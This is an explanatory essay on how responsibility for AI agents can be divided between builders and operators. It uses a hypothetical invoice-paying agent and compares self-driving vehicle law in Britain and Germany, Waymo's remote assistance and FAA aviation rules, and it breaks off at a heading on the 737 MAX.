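# Dividing responsibility for an AI agent between its builder and its operator

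## The two roles and the duties divided between them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions in other systems, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Usually one organisation builds the agent and another operates it. If the agent causes harm, both have contributed to it, and someone has to decide which of them should have prevented it.

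One way to divide responsibility is to make the builder responsible for how the agent behaves and the operator responsible for monitoring it, intervening and handling incidents. The builder is the organisation that makes the agent and offers it for use, and the operator is the organisation that uses it in its own business and under its own authority. British law on self-driving vehicles already divides responsibility roughly this way, and aviation and pharmacy have older versions of the split. Whether it suits software agents depends mostly on what each side can control and observe.

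### The parties around an agent

The term "agent" has no settled definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal. A language model does the planning. Written instructions give the agent its role and limits. Tools connect it to mailboxes, databases or payment systems, and permissions on those tools determine what it may read and change. Agents often have a memory, and usually a log of what they did. The framework also separates how much an agent can access from how freely it can choose its steps. For example, an agent that follows a rigid script but can access every bank account poses a different risk from one that chooses its own steps but can only read a database.

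An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm only when a person acts on its output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to be able to change things on a computer and reliably make at least three tool calls unaided.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler with 200 staff buys an agent to approve and pay supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices as they arrive by email, compares each with the purchase orders, and pays anything under €50,000 without asking anyone. An accounts clerk starts it each morning and gets a list of the day's payments each evening. One day a forged invoice for €40,000 arrives in the name of a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The agent approves and pays it, and the money has left the fraudster's account before the clerk opens the list.

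The model maker is the company that trained the underlying model. It controls the training, and therefore the model's general tendencies, including how readily the model accepts what a document says. It knows the weaknesses its own tests found, but it has probably never heard of the wholesaler.

The agent builder made the product around the model. It wrote the standing instructions, connected the tools and chose the default settings, and it can see its own test results. It does not know who the wholesaler's suppliers are or how often they change banks. The model maker and the agent builder together make up the builder. They may be one firm but are often two. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

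The wholesaler is the operator. It decided to hand invoices to an agent, gave the agent access to the company's bank account, set the €50,000 threshold and chose who would read the evening list. It knows its suppliers and can phone them, but it cannot look inside the model. The clerk is the user, the person who gives a running agent its task. In other businesses the user is a customer. A user controls the request and sees what the screen shows.

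The last party is the outsider, in this case the genuine supplier. The agent has marked the order as settled, so the supplier's own invoice looks like a duplicate and goes unpaid. The supplier had no control over any of this and no reason to know that an agent was involved.

The agent is not on the list because it has no money to pay with and fining it would serve no purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching obligations directly to some agents, much as maritime law lets a court arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach. Its main case is an agent with no identifiable owner, whereas the wholesaler's agent has a seller and a buyer who can both be found.

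Knowledge is divided among the firms in this chain. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe developers who know how their models fail and businesses at the other end who know how the models are used, but neither has the other's knowledge. Some risks belong to neither because they arise only when different firms' components interact. Staufer and colleagues reach the same view of products that companies configure for their own workflows. They call the resulting agent a "joint product" of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

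Their figures suggest that a buyer can learn little from the outside. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 13 such workplace products, 104 items in all, and found nothing public for 69. The survey covers only public documents available at the end of 2025, so a large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement, though a wholesaler with 200 staff probably has less leverage.

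Other documents use the word "operator" differently. The EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI, uses it for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this umbrella term lets the law set some rules for everyone and vary the rest by role. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "operators" for those who build on its programming interface, as distinct from end users. That meaning is closer to the agent's builder, although a firm that builds an agent for its own use would be both builder and operator.

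"Deployer" is just as ambiguous. For Reed and colleagues it means the firm that adapts a model into a product, while in the AI Act it means, roughly, the business that uses the product. The Act also uses the term "downstream provider", which the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists in its glossary. It means a firm that builds a system around an AI model, whether the model is its own or someone else's.

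| Party | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | provider of a general-purpose AI model | developer | model developer |
| Agent builder | provider, or downstream provider | deployer | system provider or app developer |
| Operator | deployer | user | deployer |

### Who owes which duty

The builder has the behaviour duty, which is to ensure that the agent acts safely and lawfully within its operating limits. Those limits are the tasks, places and conditions for which the builder says the system is fit. The operator has the operating duties, which are supervision, intervention and incident response. Supervision means noticing, live or from records, that the agent is doing something wrong. Intervention means stopping, restricting, correcting or reversing what it does. Incident response means containing the harm, keeping the evidence, telling those who must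 know, finding the cause and preventing a repeat.

For the wholesaler, the behaviour duty would cover whether the agent checks a changed bank account before paying into it. The operating duties would cover whether the clerk spots the payment, whether anyone can freeze the agent, and who rings the bank.

Supervision cannot mean approving every action. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If the researcher reviews each one as it happens, the agent saves no work. Reviewing only the overall pattern still saves work but can come too late, since some harms show up only after many small actions. The wholesaler has the same choice between having a clerk recheck every invoice and having one read a list after the money has been paid.

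The argument for dividing duties between builder and operator is that each duty should go to whoever has the means to perform it. This rule has long been applied to machines. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), people hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it does not. The operating manual makes the operator responsible by specifying how the machine will respond, which gives the operator control over it. For example, someone who burns a house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

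The rule looks sensible when applied to agents. Only the builder can retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions or test the agent on thousands of forged invoices before selling it, but the clerk who knows that this supplier has used the same bank for years works for the wholesaler.

IMDA, however, holds that organisations remain accountable for what the agents they deploy do, even if they bought those agents from someone else. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated business, while giving more weight to the firms further up the chain that shaped the risk. On either view, the wholesaler is responsible for the payment itself as well as for failing to catch it.

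Matthias himself was more pessimistic. He argued that some machines change their rules while in use, so the manufacturer cannot predict their behavior and the operator cannot control it. He called the result a responsibility gap, a class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to fairly take responsibility for. For example, a lift system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower might one day strand an executive on the 34th floor.

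Today's agents can raise the problem even if they don't learn on the job. Reed and colleagues say it arises because the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, which may surprise everyone. But a footnote in Matthias's paper offers a partial way out: the lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warning of its dangers. If that is right, a behaviour duty requires the builder to be right about what kind of thing it is selling and where it is safe to use, but not to foresee each action. That standard is demanding, but a builder can work towards it.

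The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody will be responsible for a system's failure. In practice, the blame may instead fall on a human who had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The staff had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level and shut off pumps that should have kept running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* had blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the staff made mistakes, but they were acting on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed.

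The company running the plant looks more at fault than its staff, because managers had let a recurring pipe blockage go on for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. The distinction between company and staff matters when dividing responsibility between builder and operator, because "the operator" in Elish's cases is a person at the controls, whereas the operator of an AI agent is an organisation. Blame can shift from the builder to the wholesaler operating the agent, and then to the wholesaler's clerk.

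*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) illustrates the second slide with a medical chatbot that recommends drugs that should not be taken together. A nurse takes the blame for not catching the error, while the chatbot's provider disclaims responsibility for downstream harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis-management technology, gives the example of someone who approves a triage category with no means of checking it.

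A division of responsibility can easily produce this result by giving operators the duty to supervise and intervene without the means to do so. Some products already on sale may not provide those means. Of the 30 agents in the index, four could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

### Duty, liability and contract

Being "responsible" for an agent can mean that a regulator has told someone in advance what to do, that a court will make them pay after a harm, or that they have agreed to bear a cost. People constantly switch between these meanings, but who is responsible for the same payment can depend on which one is meant.

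A regulatory duty applies before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody has lost money. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, reasoning that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output carries the regulatory responsibility; compensation for the applicants' losses was a separate question.

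Liability determines who must pay compensation and to whom, which is a separate question from whether a firm followed the regulator's rules. A firm can follow every rule and still have to pay. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines when developers and deployers should pay under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Herbosch argues that AI mostly resembles other products and that the law needs adjusting rather than replacing, though many scholars think the existing rules don't work for AI.

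Herbosch also insists that a liability regime take account of how much control the injured person had. A driver who chooses an autonomous car has more control than a patient who does not know that the hospital is using AI. The supplier is more like the patient, while the wholesaler is more like the driver, since it chose the agent and is also the first to lose money from it.

Contracts can then shift the cost between the agent's builder and the wholesaler. The builder's terms might cap any refund at one year's fees, or a determined wholesaler might get a promise to cover fraudulent payments in full. IMDA advises companies to settle in the contract who handles security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. But a contract generally binds only its parties. The unpaid supplier never agreed to the cap and can still pursue the wholesaler for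 the price of the goods. A promise to reimburse someone's losses also doesn't normally relieve that person of a duty owed to a regulator. Even if a court found that the agent should never have paid into an unverified account, the cap the wholesaler accepted when it bought the software could leave it with most of the €40,000 loss.

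## How self-driving vehicle law separates driving from oversight

The wholesaler and its software supplier have to work out their duties from contracts and general law. For self-driving vehicles in Britain, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets out much of the division of duties. It makes one company answerable for how a vehicle drives and another responsible for dealing with anything that goes wrong on a journey without a driver. Most of the scheme is not yet in force, and ministers still have to write the detailed regulations. Even so, the Act closely matches the division between a behaviour duty and operating duties.

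### The self-driving test

The Act depends on a test in section 1. A vehicle passes if one of its features was designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

A car that is safe only because someone is ready to grab the wheel therefore fails the British standard, however well it usually drives. The Act separates driving from oversight only once the driving is good enough to need no live supervision, a condition that people applying the British model to AI agents can easily miss. An overseer cannot make up for an unsafe car. The wholesaler's invoice agent came with no assurance that it could work safely without live supervision. If its builder was counting on the clerk to catch forged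 invoices, the clerk was in the position of a safety driver, and the agent was not self-driving by the British standard.

The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction. The transport secretary decides what is acceptable, with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles, and cannot authorise any vehicle until that statement takes effect. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall.

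The Department for Transport's draft statement, published in June in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the safety standard no higher than the minimum, which is that of a careful and competent driver. The department argues that such a driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard unambitious for a machine. Industry respondents objected to a higher one because nobody has defined it in a measurable way. The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. The draft instead sets out ten principles of behaviour, such as responding to hazards, driving predictably and staying within the vehicle's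 design limits.

The test result also depends on where and when the vehicle will travel. A feature might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for a city centre. An authorisation must therefore state the locations and circumstances in which the feature passes, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a person in the driving seat. Where a vehicle has several such features, the authorisation must make it possible to tell which one was engaged at any moment. The builder of an AI agent generally writes such operating limits itself, whereas the government decides where a car has shown that it can drive.

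### The company answerable for the driving

Under section 6, every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The company is still responsible if a car passed when new but drives worse after a software update. A public register records which company is responsible for each vehicle.

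Under the Act, a software developer as well as a carmaker could take on the role, even if another firm built the brakes and the cameras. Whoever takes it on answers to the regulator for the driving as a whole. This addresses the kind of risk that, in Reed and colleagues' account of AI supply chains, belongs to no single firm. The firms can still dispute whose component failed, but the regulator does not have to wait for them to settle it.

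The company must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, suggests how to assess these requirements. Repute would depend on matters such as unspent convictions for serious offences. To show competence, the company might have to submit a documented safety management system that gives each role clear responsibilities. For good financial standing, it would need enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator's demands and pay any penalties, though an overdraft or insurance might be accepted instead of cash.

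The financial test exists because the duty continues long after the sale. A company that goes bankrupt leaves cars on the road with nobody to fix them, and a small firm that goes bankrupt could likewise leave its customers with AI agents that nobody fixes.

The company is also responsible for traffic infractions, without any proof that it was careless. A vehicle commits an infraction if, with a self-driving feature engaged, it does something that would be an offence for a human driver even if nothing could be proved about the driver's state of mind. This largely avoids Matthias's responsibility gap. Because the company took on responsibility for the driving in general, it doesn't matter under the Act whether it could have predicted that its car would go through a particular red light.

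### The person in the driving seat

Some features will need someone in the driving seat who can take over. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". While the feature is engaged, section 47 protects them from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. According to the Department for Transport, they must be awake, licensed and sober, but they need not watch the road. They could use the car's built-in screen, but not a phone. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that they chose to leave.

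The difficult moment is the handover, when the car issues a "transition demand" for the person to drive and a countdown starts. Ministers must make rules designed to ensure that the person can perceive the demand, has long enough to prepare and take control, and gets another warning when the time runs out. The car must keep driving safely during the countdown and respond safely if nobody takes over. The immunity normally ends with the countdown, but it continues if the offence results from the car's failure to respond safely.

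The Act does not set the length of the countdown. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires at least ten seconds, with visible and audible warnings, after which the car must stop itself safely. The department describes this as a de facto international benchmark, but a newer draft UN regulation leaves each manufacturer to justify its own period. The department has asked whether Britain should fix a minimum, and what evidence there is that drivers can safely resume control. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 310 metres in the ten seconds a person has to look up from a film, work out what is happening and act.

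The immunity can also continue after the handover. Suppose a car hands back control when it is already too late to avoid running a red light. The person commits no offence if the infraction results from what the car did before the handover and their driving since has been careful and competent. This gives the person some protection against becoming one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

A weakness of the protection is that the person claiming it must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the countdown had not ended. The evidence will mostly be in the car's records. Draft international guidelines would have each car log when it starts and stops driving itself, and when a human brakes or steers. Without such a log, the immunity would offer little protection. A clerk whose employer blames them for a payment made by an AI agent would need the same kind of record.

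### The company that oversees the journey

Other features need nobody in the driving seat, and the vehicle may travel empty. For these journeys, section 12 lets ministers license a "no-user-in-charge operator", or licensed journey operator, with "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems". The operator must meet the same tests of repute, finances and competence. Anyone who uses a vehicle on a public road with nobody in a position to control it commits an offence unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

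The Department for Transport's examples of problems include maintenance, unsafe loads, passengers in difficulty, emergencies and situations that the driving system cannot handle. An operator would have to monitor its vehicles and might also need to send a support vehicle, talk to passengers or the police, or advise the driving system.

Much of this work has nothing to do with driving. Even a car that drives perfectly cannot help a passenger who is having a heart attack. Operators may not be ready for this part of the job. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) criticises disjointed dealings with the emergency services. The committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers in cases of assault, coercion or medical emergency.

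The operator's staff might help with the driving from a remote operations centre by identifying an object or suggesting a path around an obstruction. The call for evidence says that such tasks "should not be safety critical" and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. For example, if a helper suggests pulling out around a parked lorry, the car still has to check for cyclists before it moves. A wrong or late answer should then delay the car rather than cause a crash, provided that the car can recognise bad advice.

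Remote driving is a different activity, in which a person at a distance steers and brakes. The department has asked how much of it to allow. A remote driver might move a broken-down vehicle to the roadside at low speed, or take over briefly when advice is not enough. A freight company might want remote drivers to cover the same few miles of minor road on every trip, because its lorries can drive themselves only on larger roads. Such routine remote driving would undo much of the division between driving and oversight, since the operator would do part of the driving.

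The call for evidence leaves open how many vehicles one helper may support at a time. That number will largely determine what the duty to detect problems means in practice, because one person can watch a handful of cars closely but with a few hundred can only answer calls. The department has also asked what training and vetting helpers need and whether to regulate their working hours.

Another open question is how much an operator may contract out. The department expects some operators to contract out maintenance, data management or even the remote operations centre, while keeping the ultimate legal responsibility. At the extreme, a licensed operator could employ only a few managers and contract out everything else. The regulator would still know whom to penalise, but the people watching the cars would work for a firm that has no licence the regulator could revoke.

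### Candour, penalties and investigations

Because the regulator judges a car largely on the company's evidence, Section 24 makes it a crime for either company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information that the rules require. The offence also covers firms still applying for the role. Information counts as relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

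The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Since a company cannot go to prison, the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require each company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

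None of this requires a company to tell the public anything, so it would not fill the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in the published safety information on AI agents. It does let the regulator obtain information that outsiders cannot. The rules may also require either company to share information with private businesses, such as vehicle manufacturers and insurers. A journey operator that keeps seeing the same fault could therefore have a legal duty to report it to the firm that can fix it.

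The regulator can impose civil sanctions for other failures. It can order a company to change its practices, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and it can suspend an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates.

The journey operator faces these sanctions only if it breaks a requirement that applies to it, whereas the authorised self-driving entity faces them whenever its car commits a traffic infraction, even if the entity has followed every rule. The only exception is an infraction "wholly caused" by the journey operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement.

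Suppose a car requests advice about a confusing junction. A helper without the training the licence requires suggests a turning with a no-entry sign, and the car misses the sign and takes the turning. The operator broke a requirement, but its failure was only part of the cause, because the car should have read the sign. The regulator can act against both companies.

The word "wholly" therefore means that the company responsible for the driving can still face these sanctions when the causes are mixed. This fits the principle that the driving system decides whether to follow any advice, because a company can rarely put all the blame on a person whose bad suggestion its car could have rejected. Compensation claims follow separate rules.

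The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without deciding who was to blame, as existing branches do for air, rail and marine accidents. They can seize equipment, order people not to disturb evidence and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports may not give an opinion on blame, but may include findings from which a reader could infer it. Two companies that share a system each have a reason to blame the other when they could be penalised, and they may be franker with an investigator who cannot impose a penalty. It is hard to predict how frank they will be, because ministers have not yet decided whether courts can use the reports as evidence.

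### What is in force

Only part of this law applies so far, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late July. Most of Part 5 of the Act, which covers permits for self-driving passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026. A permit replaces the usual taxi, private hire or bus licensing, but the government can grant one for a taxi-like service only with the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market vehicles to British customers unless the vehicles are officially recognised as self-driving.

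The consultation on the safety principles ran until 9 September 2026. By late July the government had not responded to the evidence it collected on operator licensing. In 2025 the Department for Transport expected to implement the legislation in the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won’t get UK green light until 2027* (2025). The government's page on its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also gives 2027. Until the safety principles take effect, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle, so no company can become an authorised self-driving entity.

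### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legislated earlier and divides the duties among three parties. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in officially approved operating areas. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle's electronics and radio links against attack, supply an operating manual and offer training to the people who will run the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, must maintain it and make sure someone carries out technical supervision. The technical supervisor is an individual, whereas the British overseer is normally a company.

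German law requires the vehicle to be able to drive without permanent monitoring, so the supervisor does not have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve or reject. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the driving function, and must respond when the vehicle signals a fault and contact the passengers if it stops itself. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This is much the same position as in the British call for evidence, where the vehicle must still check that proceeding is safe after a human has given permission.

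The two countries differ more over qualifications. The German implementing regulation of 2022 required an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, along with a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. Britain has not yet decided what its remote helpers need to know.

Staffing every supervisor's desk with an engineer is expensive, so fleet companies have an interest in replacing the engineering degree with training for the particular task. The case for this is fairly good, since deciding whether a car may cross a solid line takes a driver's judgement more than an engineer's. Diagnosing a faulty sensor requires more engineering skill, but one engineer on call could do that for many supervisors.

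When the duties fall on an individual, the supervisor can also easily become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over because someone else decided the fleet's size and staffing. The British approach avoids some of this problem by licensing the company, which sets the number of cars per helper and can afford to change it.

### What remote staff do in practice

American robotaxi companies already employ people in something like the British overseer's role. The best-documented case is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. On 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Each week, the fleet was driving more than four million miles and providing more than 400,000 rides. If 70 people are on duty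 around the clock, there are about 34 rides for each hour one person works, or less than two minutes of staff time per ride.

Waymo's remote staff could not supervise every ride at that ratio. Waymo says they advise only when the driving system requests help and do not passively monitor live video, as summarised in Particle's *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The car can reject their suggestions. Only a US-based response team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Interaksyon's report of the same title (2026) adds that Waymo told Congress remote staff had never done so in its operations on American roads.

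Waymo's arrangement is close to what the British call for evidence describes, but it is much better at responding to problems than at detecting them. A car that misreads a scene without registering any uncertainty doesn't request help. The British duty covers both detection and response, so a licensed operator that copied Waymo's arrangement would need another way to catch these mistakes, for example automatic alerts based on the vehicle's data. The wholesaler's agent failed in the same way when it treated the forged invoice as genuine and so didn't consult the clerk.

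In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published a report based on their answers in March. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Staff qualifications and response times varied widely. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas, and about half of its remote staff on duty were in the Philippines.

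Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the companies also had different limits for network delay and appeared to be deciding for themselves how much delay was dangerous. Waymo gave a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels a little over three metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay could be serious for someone steering remotely, but it matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because the helper will take longer than 250 milliseconds to look at the scene.

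In a letter to the federal road safety regulator, Markey called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". Markey is a critic of these companies and was arguing for federal rules, but the central finding is hard to dispute because it is that seven companies declined to give a number.

The safety record of driverless cars is harder to interpret without knowing how often they request remote help. The British consultation on safety principles cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver behind the wheel, in which its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. Remote staff were available during those miles, so the result reflects both the cars and the staff. The driving system deserves nearly all the credit if a car requests help once in ten thousand miles, but if it does so every few miles, the result is much weaker evidence of how the car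 would cope with late or wrong advice. A British regulator applying the self-driving test would need to know how often cars request help, and the candour offences give companies a strong reason to disclose this once the rules require it.

An incident involving a school bus in Austin, Texas, raises doubts about whether remote advice can ever be kept separate from safety. Hawkins (2026) links remote agents to the incident, which is under federal crash investigation. US traffic must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its warning lights flashing. If a remote agent wrongly tells a car that the lights are off and the car drives past, the advice was safety-critical, even if the operator's procedures classify it differently.

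A self-driving car's ability to reject remote advice offers limited protection. The car can reject a suggestion to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall, but if it requests help because it cannot interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Keeping remote advice from becoming safety-critical therefore requires restricting what a car may request help with. It could request a route around a closed road, but it would have to determine for itself whether children might be crossing, and wait if it could not.

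### One company in both roles

Waymo develops the driving system, runs the ride service and manages the remote assistance. If a car goes wrong after a helper's advice, one company holds both the vehicle's data and the helper's records, and it has no supplier to blame for the driving. The Department for Transport expects some British companies to hold both roles too, and has promised an integrated scheme for them. Such companies avoid many disputes over evidence and cost, so they offer little evidence of how the division would work between separate firms, as is usual with AI agents.

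In London, the British company Wayve supplies the driving system and a separate firm, Uber, supplies the ride-hailing platform for a service that began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the firms chose the older of two legal routes. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so each must have a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene. At that point no company had completed even the first stage of the process for a driverless permit in London. The driver remains legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, so Wayve and Uber have not had to settle which of them would oversee a car without a driver.

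## How aviation divides duties among designers, airlines and pilots

An airline captain, like the driver in one of Wayve's London cars, sits at the controls of a highly automated machine, but aviation law gives the captain only part of the responsibility. The designer is responsible for the type of aircraft, and the airline for its flights and the condition of its fleet. American law sets out these duties in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces. The number before the point in a section number is the part, so section 25.1309 is in Part 25, the design rules for large airliners.

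### The chain from designer to captain

A company that wants to sell a new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. To get one, the company must show by analysis, testing or both that the design meets the safety rules. Under section 21.41, the certificate also covers the aircraft's operating limitations, such as its maximum weight and speed. Section 91.9 forbids anyone to fly outside the limits in the approved flight manual. Each aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

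The designer's duties last as long as it holds the type certificate. It must supply maintenance instructions (section 21.50) and report certain kinds of failure to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of establishing that one has happened (section 21.3). If the FAA finds that only a design change will fix a dangerous fault, the designer must prepare the change and send the details to operators (section 21.99). Britain may ask self-driving companies to prove they can afford such work for the life of a vehicle. American aviation law has no such test for designers, and some old light aircraft have lasted longer than the firms that designed them.

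An airline needs an operating certificate under Part 119. The specifications attached to the certificate list the aircraft the airline may use and the kinds of flight it may make. Section 119.65 also requires qualified people in named posts, including a director of safety and a director of maintenance. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, section 121.163 requires at least 50 hours of proving flights, without ordinary passengers, for each type of aircraft and kind of operation. The FAA has already approved the aircraft by then, so these flights test the airline's ability to operate it. Nobody required the wholesaler to run a similar test, such as a week of dummy payments, before connecting its invoice agent to the bank.

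The airline has "operational control" of its flights, which section 1.1 defines as authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. On domestic routes, section 121.533 makes the captain and a dispatcher (a licensed employee on the ground) jointly responsible for planning and releasing each flight. The dispatcher then monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely.

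Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an in-flight emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The pilot therefore has the authority needed to carry out the responsibility. By contrast, a clerk who is responsible for an agent's payments but may not switch it off would be one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

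The last duty is keeping each aircraft fit to fly. Section 91.403 gives it primarily to the owner or operator, and section 121.363 does the same for airlines. An airline may pay another firm to do the maintenance but remains responsible. The captain must still decide before each flight whether the aircraft is in a safe condition (section 91.7). The two duties overlap, so the captain may catch a mechanic's mistake, but a captain walking round the aircraft can't see most of what a mechanic can.

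### How one fault becomes an order to every operator

Suppose a captain's seat slides backwards during take-off and pulls the captain away from the controls. The crew recovers, and a mechanic finds that the seat doesn't lock properly.

Section 121.703 requires the airline to report any defect that it believes could endanger a flight within about four days of finding it. The airline will normally tell the designer too, because it wants a repair. The designer's engineers compare the report with others and with the drawings. Replacing the part is enough if one worn part caused the fault, but if the design caused it, every aircraft with that seat may have the same problem. The designer then usually publishes a service bulletin, which describes a modification but normally doesn't require airlines to make it.

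The FAA can make the modification compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. It must first find that an unsafe condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design (section 39.5). The FAA usually publishes a draft for comment, but in an emergency it can issue the directive immediately. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, describes the work and sets a deadline as a date or a number of flight hours or landings. After the deadline, anyone who flies an unmodified aircraft breaks the law (section 39.7), and each flight is a separate violation. An operator who prefers another method can ask the FAA to approve it.

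A 2023 directive ordered a modification to the pilots' seats on one type of aircraft to keep them from sliding. In 2025 the FAA had to issue another directive because workers had refitted some of the seats' stops and packers unevenly. Modified seats then failed to lock and could move backwards during take-off or landing, which was the danger the modification was meant to remove. The FAA learned of this only because reports kept coming in after the first directive's deadline.

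This system depends on the aircraft being similar. The FAA can draw a conclusion about hundreds of aircraft from a fault in one because they share an approved design and their owners need approval for any major change to it. By contrast, the builder of an AI agent may replace the underlying model from one month to the next, and each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools. If one wholesaler's agent pays a forged invoice, another wholesaler's agent may be safe, or it may have the same weakness in a form that needs a different fix.

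The FAA also needs to know who must comply with its directives, and it can find every aircraft's owner because aircraft have to be on a national register. No comparable register lists the companies that run AI agents. A builder that hosts its agent online knows its customers and can correct the agent for all of them in an afternoon, much faster than any airline fleet can comply with a directive. It can't do the same for a firm that downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers.

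Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to judge the designer's explanation of a fault, because the designer has an interest in concluding that the fault is small, cheap to fix or caused by the pilots. The FAA employs engineers who can check the analysis, although American law lets it delegate much certification work to the manufacturers' own staff. Neither Boeing nor the FAA questioned an assumption about pilots closely enough when assessing the 737 MAX.

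### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

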